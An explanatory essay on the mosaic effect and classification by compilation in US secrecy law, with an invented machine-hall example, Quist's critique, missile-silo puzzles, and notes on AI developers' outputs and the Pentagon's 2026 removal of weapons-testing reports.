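# The Mosaic Effect and Classification by Compilation, from Government Records to AI Models

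## What the mosaic effect is

The mosaic effect means that pieces of information that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when somebody combines them. Intelligence services have long worked this way, and governments have long cited the effect as a reason to keep small facts secret. AI developers now face a similar problem. They guard the model itself, but they sell millions of its answers and publish much about its performance, and a rival can collect all of this over time.

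An invented example shows how the mosaic effect works. An agency runs a hall of code-breaking machines, some old and some new, and the only secret is how many are new. Three ordinary documents are public. The delivery schedule lists 100 machines, all in identical crates. The staff list names three crews of operators, so the hall runs around the clock. The power bill shows 14,400 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady draw of 600 kilowatts over 24 hours. The makers' catalogues list a draw of 5 kilowatts for an old machine and 10 for a new one. A hundred old machines would draw 500 kilowatts, and replacing one with a new machine adds 5, so the extra 100 kilowatts mean that 20 of the machines are new.

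The secret survives if any one of the three documents is missing. Without the power bill, the number of new machines could be anything from 0 to 100. Without the delivery schedule, 600 kilowatts fits 60 new machines and no old ones, 120 old ones and no new ones, or many mixtures in between. Without the staff list, a reader cannot tell whether the hall runs for 24 hours a day or 16, so the same bill fits either 20 new machines or 80. (A real hall also uses power for cooling and lights, so a real analyst would get a range rather than an exact figure, but a range may be all she needs.) The clerk who released each paper made no mistake, judged by that paper alone. The agency could not have withheld the catalogues, because they never belonged to it.

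*Information Environment*, a November 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an invented scenario to illustrate the risk. A hostile actor gathers Defense Department press releases, news reports, social media posts and ship coordinates, uses them to project an aircraft carrier's route, and then targets the ship with drones or sabotages it in port. The scenario is not evidence that anyone has done this, but the department accepted eleven of GAO's twelve recommendations in full and the other in part.

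The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) officially defined the mosaic effect in May 2013, when it was pressing agencies to publish more of their data. Under its memorandum *M-13-13*, the effect occurs when a dataset poses no risk in isolation but could, combined with other available information, identify a person or threaten another interest such as security. The memorandum also sets a requirement that no agency could fully meet if taken literally. Before releasing anything potentially sensitive, agencies must consider what else is public, in any medium and from any source (quoted in InterPARES Trust's glossary for archivists, *OMB M-13-13 2013*).

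### Four notions that are easy to confuse

The mosaic effect is a fact about inference, so no statute changes whether the schedule, the staff list and the bill together determine the number of machines. It applies to a hospital's or company's records as much as to an agency's. One can test it by giving the documents to a capable outsider and seeing whether she works out the secret.

The mosaic theory is a legal argument that relies on the effect. For example, an agency might refuse a request for the staff list because a foreign intelligence service could combine it with the schedule and the power bill. The legal scholar David Pozen examined the argument in a 2005 article for the *Yale Law Journal*. His abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, describes a basic precept of intelligence gathering, that items of little use alone can become significant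 when combined with others. He thinks the theory is essentially valid but that agencies' use of it is open to abuse. The argument can fail in a given case even when the effect is real, for instance because the power bill was never public. Agencies have also used the argument outside requests for documents. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts how a federal appeals court let the government close immigration hearings of people it had detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The judges reasoned that even the absence of information at a hearing could help terrorists by showing them what investigators had not yet found.

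In classification by compilation, an official classifies a compilation, which the government defines as an aggregation of pre-existing unclassified items. For example, an official puts three such documents into one folder and stamps the folder "Secret" because together they reveal a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Each document stays unclassified and may circulate, but the combination is secret. This differs in practice from the mosaic theory, under which an agency withholds a single document. The stamp binds the people who handle the folder, but it doesn't stop an outsider from obtaining the same three documents separately and combining them herself.

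Bulk collection does harm through quantity alone. If a thief copies the home addresses of 100,000 soldiers, the theft is far worse than the loss of one address, but the harm is of the same kind and doesn't depend on learning anything new by comparing the addresses. The best-known American example is the National Security Agency's former programme of collecting telephone records in bulk. Challengers argued in court that the records together gave a picture of a person's life that no single call gave, which is a claim about the mosaic effect as well as bulk collection. The distinction is still useful because a large collection only supplies the material for the mosaic effect, and someone or something must draw the inferences.

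That second job has become easier. Older software for intelligence analysts linked records through a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number. Language models can link them through the substance and style of what a person wrote, without a shared identifier. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. When an agency judged a document harmless ten years ago, its judgment depended partly on how much tedious work it expected an adversary to do.

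American lawyers also use "mosaic theory" for a doctrine under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. That doctrine limits what the government may gather about people, not what it may withhold. It took its name from secrecy law in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010). Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, on public roads where anyone might have seen it. The appeals court held that the month of movements was private as a whole although each trip was not, and likened its reasoning to the mosaic theory that the government invokes in national security cases. The Supreme Court reviewed the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and decided it on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car, though five justices also thought that such long tracking invaded privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the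 Court held that obtaining seven days of phone-location records was a search, and left open whether the same was true of shorter periods. On 29 June 2026, it held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining two hours of location data was a search, because the protection applies whatever the quantity. The majority added that officers could easily get round a threshold: if six hours of data were exempt, they might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the Fourth Amendment theory in practice. For phone location that seems right, since courts no longer have to ask how much data makes a search. The ruling does not affect the mosaic theory in secrecy law.

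### What an AI developer guards and what it publishes

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly, using enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, until it performs well. A fairly short program then uses the weights to turn a user's text into a reply. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the whole model, without having to infer any of it. They can run it on their own machines and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get it back, so developers who keep their weights private put great effort into securing them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a US presidential directive that agencies help guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

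A great deal of material exists besides the weights. Outputs are what the model returns to users, such as prose, computer code or a translation. A reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working towards an answer; developers often hide it or show only a summary. An evaluation score is a test result, such as the share of a set of programming problems the model solved. The evaluation log records the run behind that score, including the prompts, the outputs, the model's calls to outside tools such as a search engine, and the result on every item. The log can fill thousands of pages even if the score takes up only one line in a table.

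Developers have good reasons to release much of this information. They sell the outputs, customers use scores to judge what they are buying, and governments and outside researchers want to see the results of safety tests. Outsiders need logs to check whether a score came from real ability or from a fault in the test. A single answer also reveals almost nothing about the weights, because it is only a few hundred words long and the weights may be hundreds of billions of numbers.

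But that reasoning, like the clerk's, considers one item at a time, and distillation in particular challenges it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it to another developer's model without access to the weights, and developers have complained of organised campaigns to do so. Distillation also makes it harder to distinguish the mosaic effect from mere quantity, because the copier needs very many answers but gains from them an ability that no single answer contains.

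Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can already copy those models. The training recipe (the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the methods of correction) may still be a secret that someone could infer from scores and logs.

### How the US government classifies information

A company can protect such secrets by contract, by trade secret law and by locking things up, but only the government can classify information. Presidents have set most of the rules for classification by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* traces these orders back to one that Franklin Roosevelt signed in March 1940. The current rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

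The order has three levels, based on the expected harm from disclosure. "Confidential" requires that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, "Secret" serious damage, and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. National security here means national defence and foreign relations. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they doubt which one applies. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or scientific matters relating to national security, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. That last condition excludes most of what a private AI developer knows, unless the developer is working for the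 government.

Few people may make the initial decision to classify information. They are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and those to whom these officials delegate the power in writing. Everyone else who marks a document "Secret" is applying a decision that one of them has already made, usually one recorded in a classification guide. A guide lists which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which studies government secrecy, reported that more than two thousand guides were in use in January 2010 and described them as the detailed operating instructions of the whole classification system. Listing facts individually works for those that are sensitive on their own. A guide for the machine hall would list the number of new machines, but probably not the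 power bills, unless its author had already thought of combining the bills with other facts.

### How a request for records becomes a lawsuit

Judges usually encounter the mosaic theory in cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers records that an agency has properly classified under an executive order. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency may classify a document even after someone has requested it, but it must classify each document individually, and its head, deputy head or senior official for secrecy must take part in or direct the work.

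A requester who is refused records first appeals within the agency and can then sue in federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency must justify what it withholds. But the requester has not seen the documents and cannot easily dispute what they contain, so there is rarely a trial. Instead, agency officials submit affidavits, sworn statements describing the records and the harm their release would do, and the judge usually rules on those. In national security cases, courts give these statements substantial weight, reasoning that judges know less about foreign intelligence services than the officials do.

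The judge may also read the disputed records in private. This can settle a dispute over an ordinary secret, because the records contain the sensitive passage. It helps much less with a mosaic claim, because the reason for withholding a record such as a staff list lies in other documents, some of them perhaps known only to the adversary.

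## When the US government may classify a compilation

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order lets an official classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

Under the first test, the relationship revealed by the compilation must meet the conditions that apply to any other secret, including that it falls into a listed category and that the official can identify or describe the damage from disclosing it. She therefore has to know what the relationship is, and a feeling that the papers would be useful to somebody is not enough. The second test rules out classifying a compilation because one of its papers contains a secret. In that case, the official should classify only that paper.

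Because the sentence uses the word "may", an official can decide not to classify a compilation even if it meets both tests. The sentence is in a section of prohibitions and limits, a few lines below a ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, spare an agency embarrassment, or restrain competition. That ban also applies to compilations.

### The rule applied to the machine hall

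Suppose an official at the agency with the code-breaking machines finds a folder containing the delivery schedule, the staff list, the power bill and a page copied from the makers' catalogues. Together they show that 20 of the 100 machines are new. The folder passes the first test because cryptology is a listed category and the official can describe the damage. A foreign government that knew the number of new machines could estimate which of its codes the hall can break, and would replace those first. None of the four papers gives the number, so the folder also passes the second test, and the official may classify it as Secret.

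Suppose the delivery schedule lists the model of each machine instead of 100 identical crates. Anyone can count the 20 new machines from the schedule alone, so the folder adds nothing and fails the second test. If the agency has not released the schedule, the official can classify the schedule itself. A folder can also fail the first test. If the agency closed the hall years ago and scrapped the machines, the papers together still reveal a number that none of them contains, but the official would struggle to describe any harm in disclosing it.

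The passing case looks simpler than it is because the folder includes the catalogue page. Without that page, the folder shows that a hall draws 600 kilowatts, but a reader who doesn't know how much power each type of machine uses can't work out the number. It is unclear whether the three remaining papers "reveal" it, because the order doesn't specify how much outside knowledge to assume. Its wording suits a folder that contains the whole secret, whereas an adversary usually supplies part of the mosaic from elsewhere. An official could answer that any competent reader knows the catalogues. But if outside knowledge counts, she could go further and classify the power bill alone, because the reader may also know the schedule and the staff list.

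### From "context" to "compilation"

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12356, of 1982, took roughly that view. It told officials to classify information in the listed categories if its disclosure, "either by itself or in the context of other information", could reasonably be expected to damage national security. This made the mosaic theory part of the standard for classifying each individual document, so the power bill could qualify even if no one had compiled it with other records.

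Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12958, issued in 1995, dropped the phrase from the general standard and gave compilations a separate rule with the two tests. George W. Bush's Executive Order 13292, issued in 2003, amended the Clinton order but kept the tests. The Bush version, as quoted in a Federation of American Scientists article on Navy secrecy, matches the Obama version word for word.

The 1995 change considerably narrowed the written rule on classifying compilations. An official now classifies the relationship that a collection reveals and puts the classification marking on the collection. The practical effect was smaller, because agencies kept telling judges that a single harmless-looking item could complete a mosaic someone was assembling, and judges often accepted this.

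No later order had replaced Obama's by the beginning of December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, writes the directive that agencies must follow in carrying out the order. As of 16 July 2026, that directive, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), was still based on the Obama order. ISOO's list of notices, with entries up to 4 November 2026, contains no announcement of a successor and still includes a 2017 notice on classification by compilation.

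### Who decides and what the folder must carry

An employee can ordinarily classify a compilation without a senior official. Under ISOO's directive, if a classification guide already lists the combination, the employee applies the decision recorded there. If the combination reveals something new, the employee must refer it to an official who has the power to make initial decisions. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* summarises the 2017 notice as explaining when a compilation needs an initial decision and who makes it. Under the order, the employee must protect the material in the meantime, and the responsible agency has 30 days to decide.

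The official doesn't have to write down the expected damage when she classifies something, but she must be able to do so later if somebody challenges the decision. A document normally takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph, so a reader can see from the markings which paragraph makes it secret. In a compilation, every paragraph may be marked "(U)" for unclassified while the cover is marked "Secret". The directive therefore also requires clear instructions, kept with the compilation, on when the parts together are classified and when they aren't.

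Such instructions are harder to write than they sound. For the machine hall, the official might write that the schedule, the staff list and the power bill are unclassified separately and Secret together. That leaves unclear how to treat any two of them. The schedule and the bill, read with the catalogues, narrow the number of new machines to either 20 or 80. The order's test is whether a compilation reveals the relationship, and it has no measure for revealing most of it. The accounts clerk who handles only power bills is the person most likely to release one, but he never sees the instructions because they stay with the folder.

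The Defense Department tries to close that gap through its classification guides. Its manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide*, in force since 17 January 2025, requires the classifying official to decide on compilations and record the decision in the programme's guide. The entry must make clear what is classified, at what level and for how long. The official should also check whether another official has already classified the same combination. For each classified item in a guide, the manual calls for three short statements: why the item needs protection, what damage disclosure would do, and how staff may discuss the subject in unclassified terms. The manual also extends compilation beyond the order's wording to cover items classified at a low level that warrant a higher one when combined.

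On 21 July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions on the Navy's classification guides, covering subjects from undersea warfare to deception. Under each instruction, officials were to consider classification by compilation when updating a guide, because of the large volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists commented that the policy was disputed and was open to misuse, since it depended even more on subjective judgment than ordinary classification does.

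The Navy's wording is defensible if volume is only a reason to look for a revealing relationship in the data. Ten years of the machine hall's power bills would show that daily use rose from 12,000 to 14,400 kilowatt-hours, and in which month. Anyone who knew the hall had always had 100 machines could then tell when the new ones arrived, which no single bill would show. But a reader still has to find and name that relationship, however many bills there are. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual likewise tells officials to avoid classifying data merely because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage. It says a compilation qualifies because the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The department's training material, *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, warns staff more bluntly that unclassified data may become more sensitive, or even classified,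 if somebody aggregates it.

Databases make the system harder to apply because each search can create a new combination of records. Under ISOO's directive, software that cannot determine the right marking for a page of results should mark the page at the highest level of anything in the database. This default is cautious when the database contains classified records, but when every record is unclassified, the highest level is "unclassified", so users get no warning when a search brings the schedule, the staff list and the bill together. The directive leaves users to mark any document they make from the results correctly and to ask the database's owner if they are in doubt.

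The order says that people who hold classified material are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its status if they think it is wrong. The agency must respond in writing within 60 days or, if it cannot, acknowledge the challenge and give a date by which it will respond. A challenger who has had no response after 120 days can go to an interagency panel. This process can correct a mistaken classification only if someone with access to the material objects. An outsider who wants a document from a classified compilation has to use the Freedom of Information Act.

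### Controlled information and the 2026 guidance on AI

Controlled unclassified information, a category below the three levels of classification, is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as certain technical data and personal records. Agencies can also use this category to respond to the mosaic effect. For example, many of the Defense Department's classification guides contain no classified information, but the manual bars their public release and says that they may need control, because a list of unclassified facts about a programme can point to what is critical in it. Agencies can apply the label without meeting the two tests of section 1.7(e), but the information must still fit one of the categories that the law, regulation or policy protects.

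On 30 March, ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-01, on the responsible use of classified and controlled information with artificial intelligence. The notice forbids agency staff to enter such information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment not approved for that information. Under the notice, agencies should also bring their technology, security and classification staff together before they permit such information on any AI system, and update their policies accordingly.

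The notice sorts systems into open, closed and asymmetric, according to how information flows through them. An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system stays as its developers left it. An asymmetric system can read new outside material but doesn't pass on what the user gives it.

These rules all concern what users put into an AI system. The notice does not mention compilations or the mosaic effect, and it has no procedure for a system that combines permitted inputs into something secret. An employee who gives a public chatbot three unclassified, uncontrolled papers and asks what they imply breaks no rule in the notice, though he may break one of his agency's. If the chatbot answers that 20 of the machines are new, the general rule requires him to protect the answer and refer it to someone who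 can classify it, but by then a copy may be on the chatbot company's computers.

An asymmetric system avoids that leak, but it is also well suited to making compilations, because it can read an agency's records alongside the public web. The answer would stay within the agency, but the agency would still need somebody to notice that it was sensitive. In September, ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-07, which gives broader guidance on the controlled-information programme and lists the AI notice among the policies it is meant to implement.

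### Private information and the nuclear exception

The order's most important limit for a private company is that it covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. An AI developer's evaluation logs might expose its training methods, and those methods might matter to national security, but the order doesn't cover the logs if the company made them for its own purposes. Officials therefore can't classify them, even if they reveal something sensitive when read together. The company can still restrict access to the logs, and the government can ask it to.

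If a federal agency tests the company's model, or pays the company to run the tests, the results are information produced by or for the government and can be classified if they meet the other conditions. The order's duty to protect and refer new material also applies to contractors, licensees and grantees, so a laboratory doing government work may have to send its own findings to an agency for a decision on classification. A firm that does some work for the government and some for itself may have logs from both that describe the same model.

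Nuclear information is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which Congress first created in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Data qualifies because of its subject, even if the government does not own it and no official has decided to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has produced Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to silence a private person on that ground.

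Restricted Data also stays classified longer. An ordinary secret must have a date or event at which it is declassified, normally no more than 25 years away, with longer terms for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. ISOO's directive prohibits automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data until the Department of Energy removes the designation. It also directs agencies to avoid mixing Restricted Data with other classified information in one document. If they must mix them, the line for the declassification date reads "not applicable" for the Restricted Data portions.

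If a private researcher combines published facts about radar, the result belongs to her, but a compilation of published facts about warheads may fall under the Atomic Energy Act even if she has never worked for the government. The nuclear agencies also follow the keystone principle, which forbids splitting classified information into parts that are each unclassified. Congress has passed no comparable law under which private knowledge about AI can be secret from the start.

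### The weapons-testing reports

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's office of operational testing removed from its website the links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in combat conditions before the military buys them in quantity, and its director reports the findings every year. The removal put the mosaic effect into the news and raised the question of what the compilation rule is for.

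The department called the removal a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. According to Defense News, an official explained to another outlet that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of the US military's vulnerabilities from the reports. This is a mosaic argument, since every report was unclassified and had gone through release, and the official was concerned about what AI could infer from them together. The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*, a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, lists the episode as a hazard because no one had reported any actual harm done with AI.

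Defense News reported that readers now need a Common Access Card to reach the collection. The department issues these cards to military personnel, civilian staff and some contractors. POGO reported more precisely that the office's publications page no longer has a menu of annual reports, and that the one document still listed there, the current list of weapons programmes the office oversees, requires the card.

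One statute requires the office to send Congress an annual report that, as quoted by POGO, "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", which rules out both the controlled-information label and a "Secret" stamp. Another requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must by law submit to Congress. POGO concluded that the removal appeared to violate federal law and saw no way for a wish for better operational security to override the statutes.

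Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats with senior posts on armed services subcommittees, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in August, asking for answers by the 26th. They argued that the office exists in large part to tell the public whether major weapons are safe and effective, and that publishing its findings helps get dangerous faults fixed. Recent cuts to the office made critics more suspicious. Defense News reported that it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a memo from Hegseth in May 2025. By POGO's count, the number of programmes it oversees fell from 251 to 152.

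Probably no one used the compilation rule. Operational security is the practice of keeping useful unclassified details from an adversary. The explanations that POGO and Defense News reported contain no reference to classification or to any of the steps that a classified compilation requires, such as a decision by an authorised official or an entry in a guide, though a guide might itself be secret.

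POGO found that the annual reports were still on the department's site on 17 August, available to anyone who had a file's address or found it through a search engine. This does not prove that nobody had classified the collection, because under section 1.7(e) each report would stay unclassified even if the collection were classified. An official who wanted to break up the collection while leaving its items alone might take down the list of links and leave the files, as the office did.

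If the department had tried to use the rule, its public reason would not have been enough. A "profile of vulnerabilities" describes a kind of product, and the first test requires a particular relationship. There may be one. For instance, five weapons might share a faulty part, and a reader might discover this only by comparing the reports on all five. But the office's job is to record what failed in testing, so much of any profile would repeat what is already in individual reports, and the second test excludes that. The point about AI has some merit, because if software can compare 25 years of reports in an afternoon, an adversary is more likely to find any relationship that exists, and the expected damage is greater. But a fault described openly in one report is still not a new discovery when software finds it.

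Even a valid classification of the whole set would have achieved little, since the law requires the department to publish each report and anyone may collect them. Because the department chose operational security instead of classification, the order's ban on classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment did not apply. An official who merely takes down a menu also does not have to identify any damage, though the two publication statutes still bind the department.

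Under the order, an agency may reclassify information that the government has declassified and released only if the agency head approves it in writing, document by document, and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. For material on the internet, ISOO's directive tells agencies to consider how often people have opened it and whether they have copied or publicised it. These rules don't strictly apply to reports that were never classified, but the same practical problem arises, and documents that had been online for years plainly can't be recovered. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the reports has very likely had them for a long time. POGO has posted copies of the reports it could find, together with past oversight lists from the office's website and elsewhere. In May the office's own page had linked to only the latest of those lists, so the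 public collection is now more complete than the one the Pentagon took down.

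## Whether harmless parts can make up a secret

The compilation rule assumes that unclassified items can add up to a secret. Some classification officers have denied this. Arvin Quist, who held that job at the Department of Energy's K-25 Site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, argued against it at length in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He proposed that officials should not classify a compilation if every item in it is unclassified, including any information the context reveals, and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

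The National Classification Management Society's *NCMS Viewpoints* printed a version of the paper in 1992. Its editor wrote that many readers supported Quist's conclusion but that, judging by a decade of debates, others did not. An article in the same issue started from the opposite premise, that unclassified elements could together reveal classified information and so damage national security.

### Quist's argument

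The three levels of classification rise with the expected damage, and Quist inferred from this that damage can be quantified. If releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, releasing an unclassified item does 0, because an official who expected any damage would have classified it. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so no compilation of unclassified items can do enough damage to justify classifying it.

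Quist's next premise was that an adversary can gather the items unaided. Nobody guards unclassified papers as if they were secret, so a foreign government can collect and compile them without spying. Classifying the compilation then costs money, protects nothing, and makes people take classification markings less seriously on information that does need protection. Quist also made a legal argument that the government does not control papers it leaves unguarded, so the Reagan order, then in force, did not cover them. This argument is weak because government ownership was enough for the order to apply, and an agency can own a power bill that it leaves on a desk.

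Quist then relied on the keystone principle, found in several of the Department of Energy's classification guides, which forbids dividing information classified under the Atomic Energy Act so that every part, context included, is unclassified. He compared such information to a secret photograph cut into puzzle pieces. At least one key piece must stay secret, or anyone could collect them all and reassemble the photograph. Under this principle, if unclassified pieces together make up classified information, an official has either failed to classify one of the pieces or classified the whole by mistake.

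This argument can require more secrecy, even though it sounds like a case for openness. In the machine hall, the agency would have to withhold one of the three papers from everyone, instead of classifying a folder that holds all three, though it could pick whichever paper is easiest to guard. Quist took the same view of lists of research titles, which the Defense Department had classified because they showed where its secret research was heading. If the trend is secret, he argued, the individual titles should be secret too. He also wanted officials to judge each item as if its reader were an expert who knew all the related information the government had already released.

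The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, had taken this view in the 1950s. Quist quotes its classification bulletin of 1958: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." The commission reasoned that if a subject as a whole was classified, some of the data that made it up had to be classified too. Production and shipping records can be trivial individually but together reveal an important total, so a 1959 bulletin required officials to classify enough of them to stop anyone working out the total from the rest. The commission had departed from this approach in 1950, when it told a contractor to give a file of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could combine them to calculate a Top Secret figure. Quist considered that instruction improper.

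A Defense Department committee of one former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers gave the department similar criticism. Coolidge, Fechteler and colleagues (1956) described classifying compiled unclassified data as part of an "attempt to do the impossible". Another example they gave was trying to keep secret the appearance of a test aircraft that has to roll out of a factory beside a public highway. They admitted that a compilation might help an enemy, but thought that disclosing it would probably only save the enemy some time and effort. They recommended that the department stop classifying such compilations, and accepted that it would have to pay for better records of what was already public. They shared Quist's view that an adversary can gather the items, but did not claim that the items are harmless together.

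### Two strings that make a secret

A standard construction from cryptography shows that harmless items can do harm together. The secret, S, is a string of four bits, say 1011. Four coin tosses give another string, X1, say 0110. A third string, X2, has a 0 in each place where S and X1 match and a 1 where they differ, which here gives 1101. This operation is called "xor", written X2 = S xor X1.

X1 alone reveals nothing about S, because the coin tosses had nothing to do with S. X2 alone reveals nothing either, because somebody who holds 1101 can list all 16 possible secrets, and for each there is exactly one X1 that would have produced 1101. If the secret is 0000, X1 was 1101, and if the secret is 1111, X1 was 0010. The coin tosses made all 16 values of X1 equally likely, so the holder has no reason to favour any secret over another. But if she has both strings, she can xor them and get 1011.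 The method works for a secret of any length n, because each possible X2 has a probability of 1 in 2^n, whatever the secret is.

If damage depends on what a reader learns about S, then X1 does no damage, X2 does no damage, and the pair does all the damage there is. So damage need not add. (The machine hall is a less extreme case, since two of its papers can already give part of the secret away, and measuring such partial leaks takes more mathematics.)

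Quist could reply that X2 is not harmless once X1 is public. His sum would then hold if "unclassified" meant that an item does no damage no matter what else is already public. Items could be released one at a time, each would add no damage, and the total would stay at zero. Quist's imagined reader, who knows everything already released, suggests that he had this meaning in mind. But by that standard X1 and X2 cannot both be unclassified. The sum of zeros then adds nothing to the keystone principle, because the hard part is deciding whether each item meets the standard.

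That decision can also depend on the order of release. Both strings look harmless, and either can be released safely, but the other must then stay secret. If two offices each review one string in the same week, unaware of each other's review, both will find nothing wrong and release their strings.

Quist conceded in a footnote that his sum might also fail if officials have to weigh the risks of releasing an item against the benefits. Suppose each of ten maps carries a risk of 1, and releasing one map or all ten brings the same benefit of 3. Each map passes the test on its own, but the ten together carry a risk of 10 for a benefit of 3. This example seems closer to ordinary practice than the two strings, because few real documents are as harmless as a random string, and an official who releases a document often accepts a small risk.

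### Releasable and released

The two strings do not affect Quist's point about gathering. Anyone allowed to have every part is also allowed to have the whole. If an agency posts both X1 and X2 on its website, it has disclosed S, and marking a folder that contains both as classified will not make S secret again.

But an adversary can gather all the items only if they are all available, and unclassified items may not be. An agency may be willing to release any one item without ever having released all of them. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the government's National Computer Security Center, gives the example of an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. A caller who knows an employee's name can get that person's number from the operator, who would presumably refuse to read out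 the whole book.

A limit on the total works only if someone keeps track of what each person has. To let any person have X1 or X2 but not both, an agency would need a record of who had which string and some way to stop the holders of X1 from meeting the holders of X2. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a case about unit readiness ratings, the Army claimed that it would have noticed anyone asking for the ratings one by one. Ashby and colleagues were doubtful about such monitoring in databases. A system can cap the number of entries one search returns, but a patient user can run many searches. Auditors usually look at the records long after the event, and someone who collects slowly can easily avoid attention.

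*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposed that the owner of a database name the particular secrets in it and limit how much of each one a user may see. As Ashby and colleagues describe the method, the system remembers which records it has shown each user, so a repeated request does not count twice, and it refuses any request that would take the user over the limit. It also recognises some requests for the same records in different terms. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on listing the staff of Building 1 also applies to listing the staff of Division A. The method handled only single tables and simple searches, though Motro and colleagues thought they could extend it. Counting by user also does not stop two users from pooling their records, and it is pointless for an item that is already public.

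### The missile silos

A puzzle that Quist took from a 1982 article by E. Smith shows how hard it is to decide how many unclassified facts make a classified list. In it, the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are classified. The question is whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, is classified.

If one silo's location is unclassified but the list of all 500 is secret, then at some point adding one unclassified location to an unclassified list must make the list secret. If only the complete list is secret, the rule allows an adversary to have 499 locations, or 99.8% of the targets. If any two locations together are secret, so is a local map that shows two neighbouring silos, even if a driver can see both from the road. A limit of 23 locations per list avoids both results but does not protect the full list, because 22 lists with little overlap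 can cover all 500 silos while each stays within the limit.

Counting across lists closes that gap, but it changes the rule. Once the government has published 23 locations, the 24th must be secret even though that silo is just like the others, so it is no longer true that any single location is unclassified. The resulting split of 23 public silos and 477 secret ones also satisfies the keystone principle. But an official following that principle chooses which locations to protect, while a running count protects whichever ones are still unpublished when it reaches 23.

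The limit need not be arbitrary if an official can specify the harm. Suppose there are 500 silos with one missile each, an enemy can destroy every silo he locates, and 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter him from attacking. He would have to locate at least 451 silos before he could attack undeterred, so the government can release up to 450 locations in total. But perhaps each known location makes an attack a little easier. Each release then does a little harm, and officials leave individual locations unclassified only because guarding them is impractical.

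Actual guidance has been vaguer than this. Quist's revised version of his paper, a chapter of *Security Classification of Information* (1993), described guides for communications-security materials that left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified a "substantially complete" list for a facility. He asked whether that meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. An employee who picks the figure is deciding what is secret, which only an official with the power to make initial classification decisions may do. The agency could avoid this by putting a number in the guide. The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) similarly requires an official with that power to determine whether an aggregation of data involves a compilation in the formal sense.

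### Association and quantity

The silos and the machine hall raise different problems. In its 1959 bulletin, the Atomic Energy Commission distinguished secrets that a collection reveals through association from those it reveals through quantity. Technical data may be harmless until someone connects them with a particular programme, so officials should classify whatever shows the connection. Shipping records can reveal a secret total, and officials should classify enough of them to hide it.

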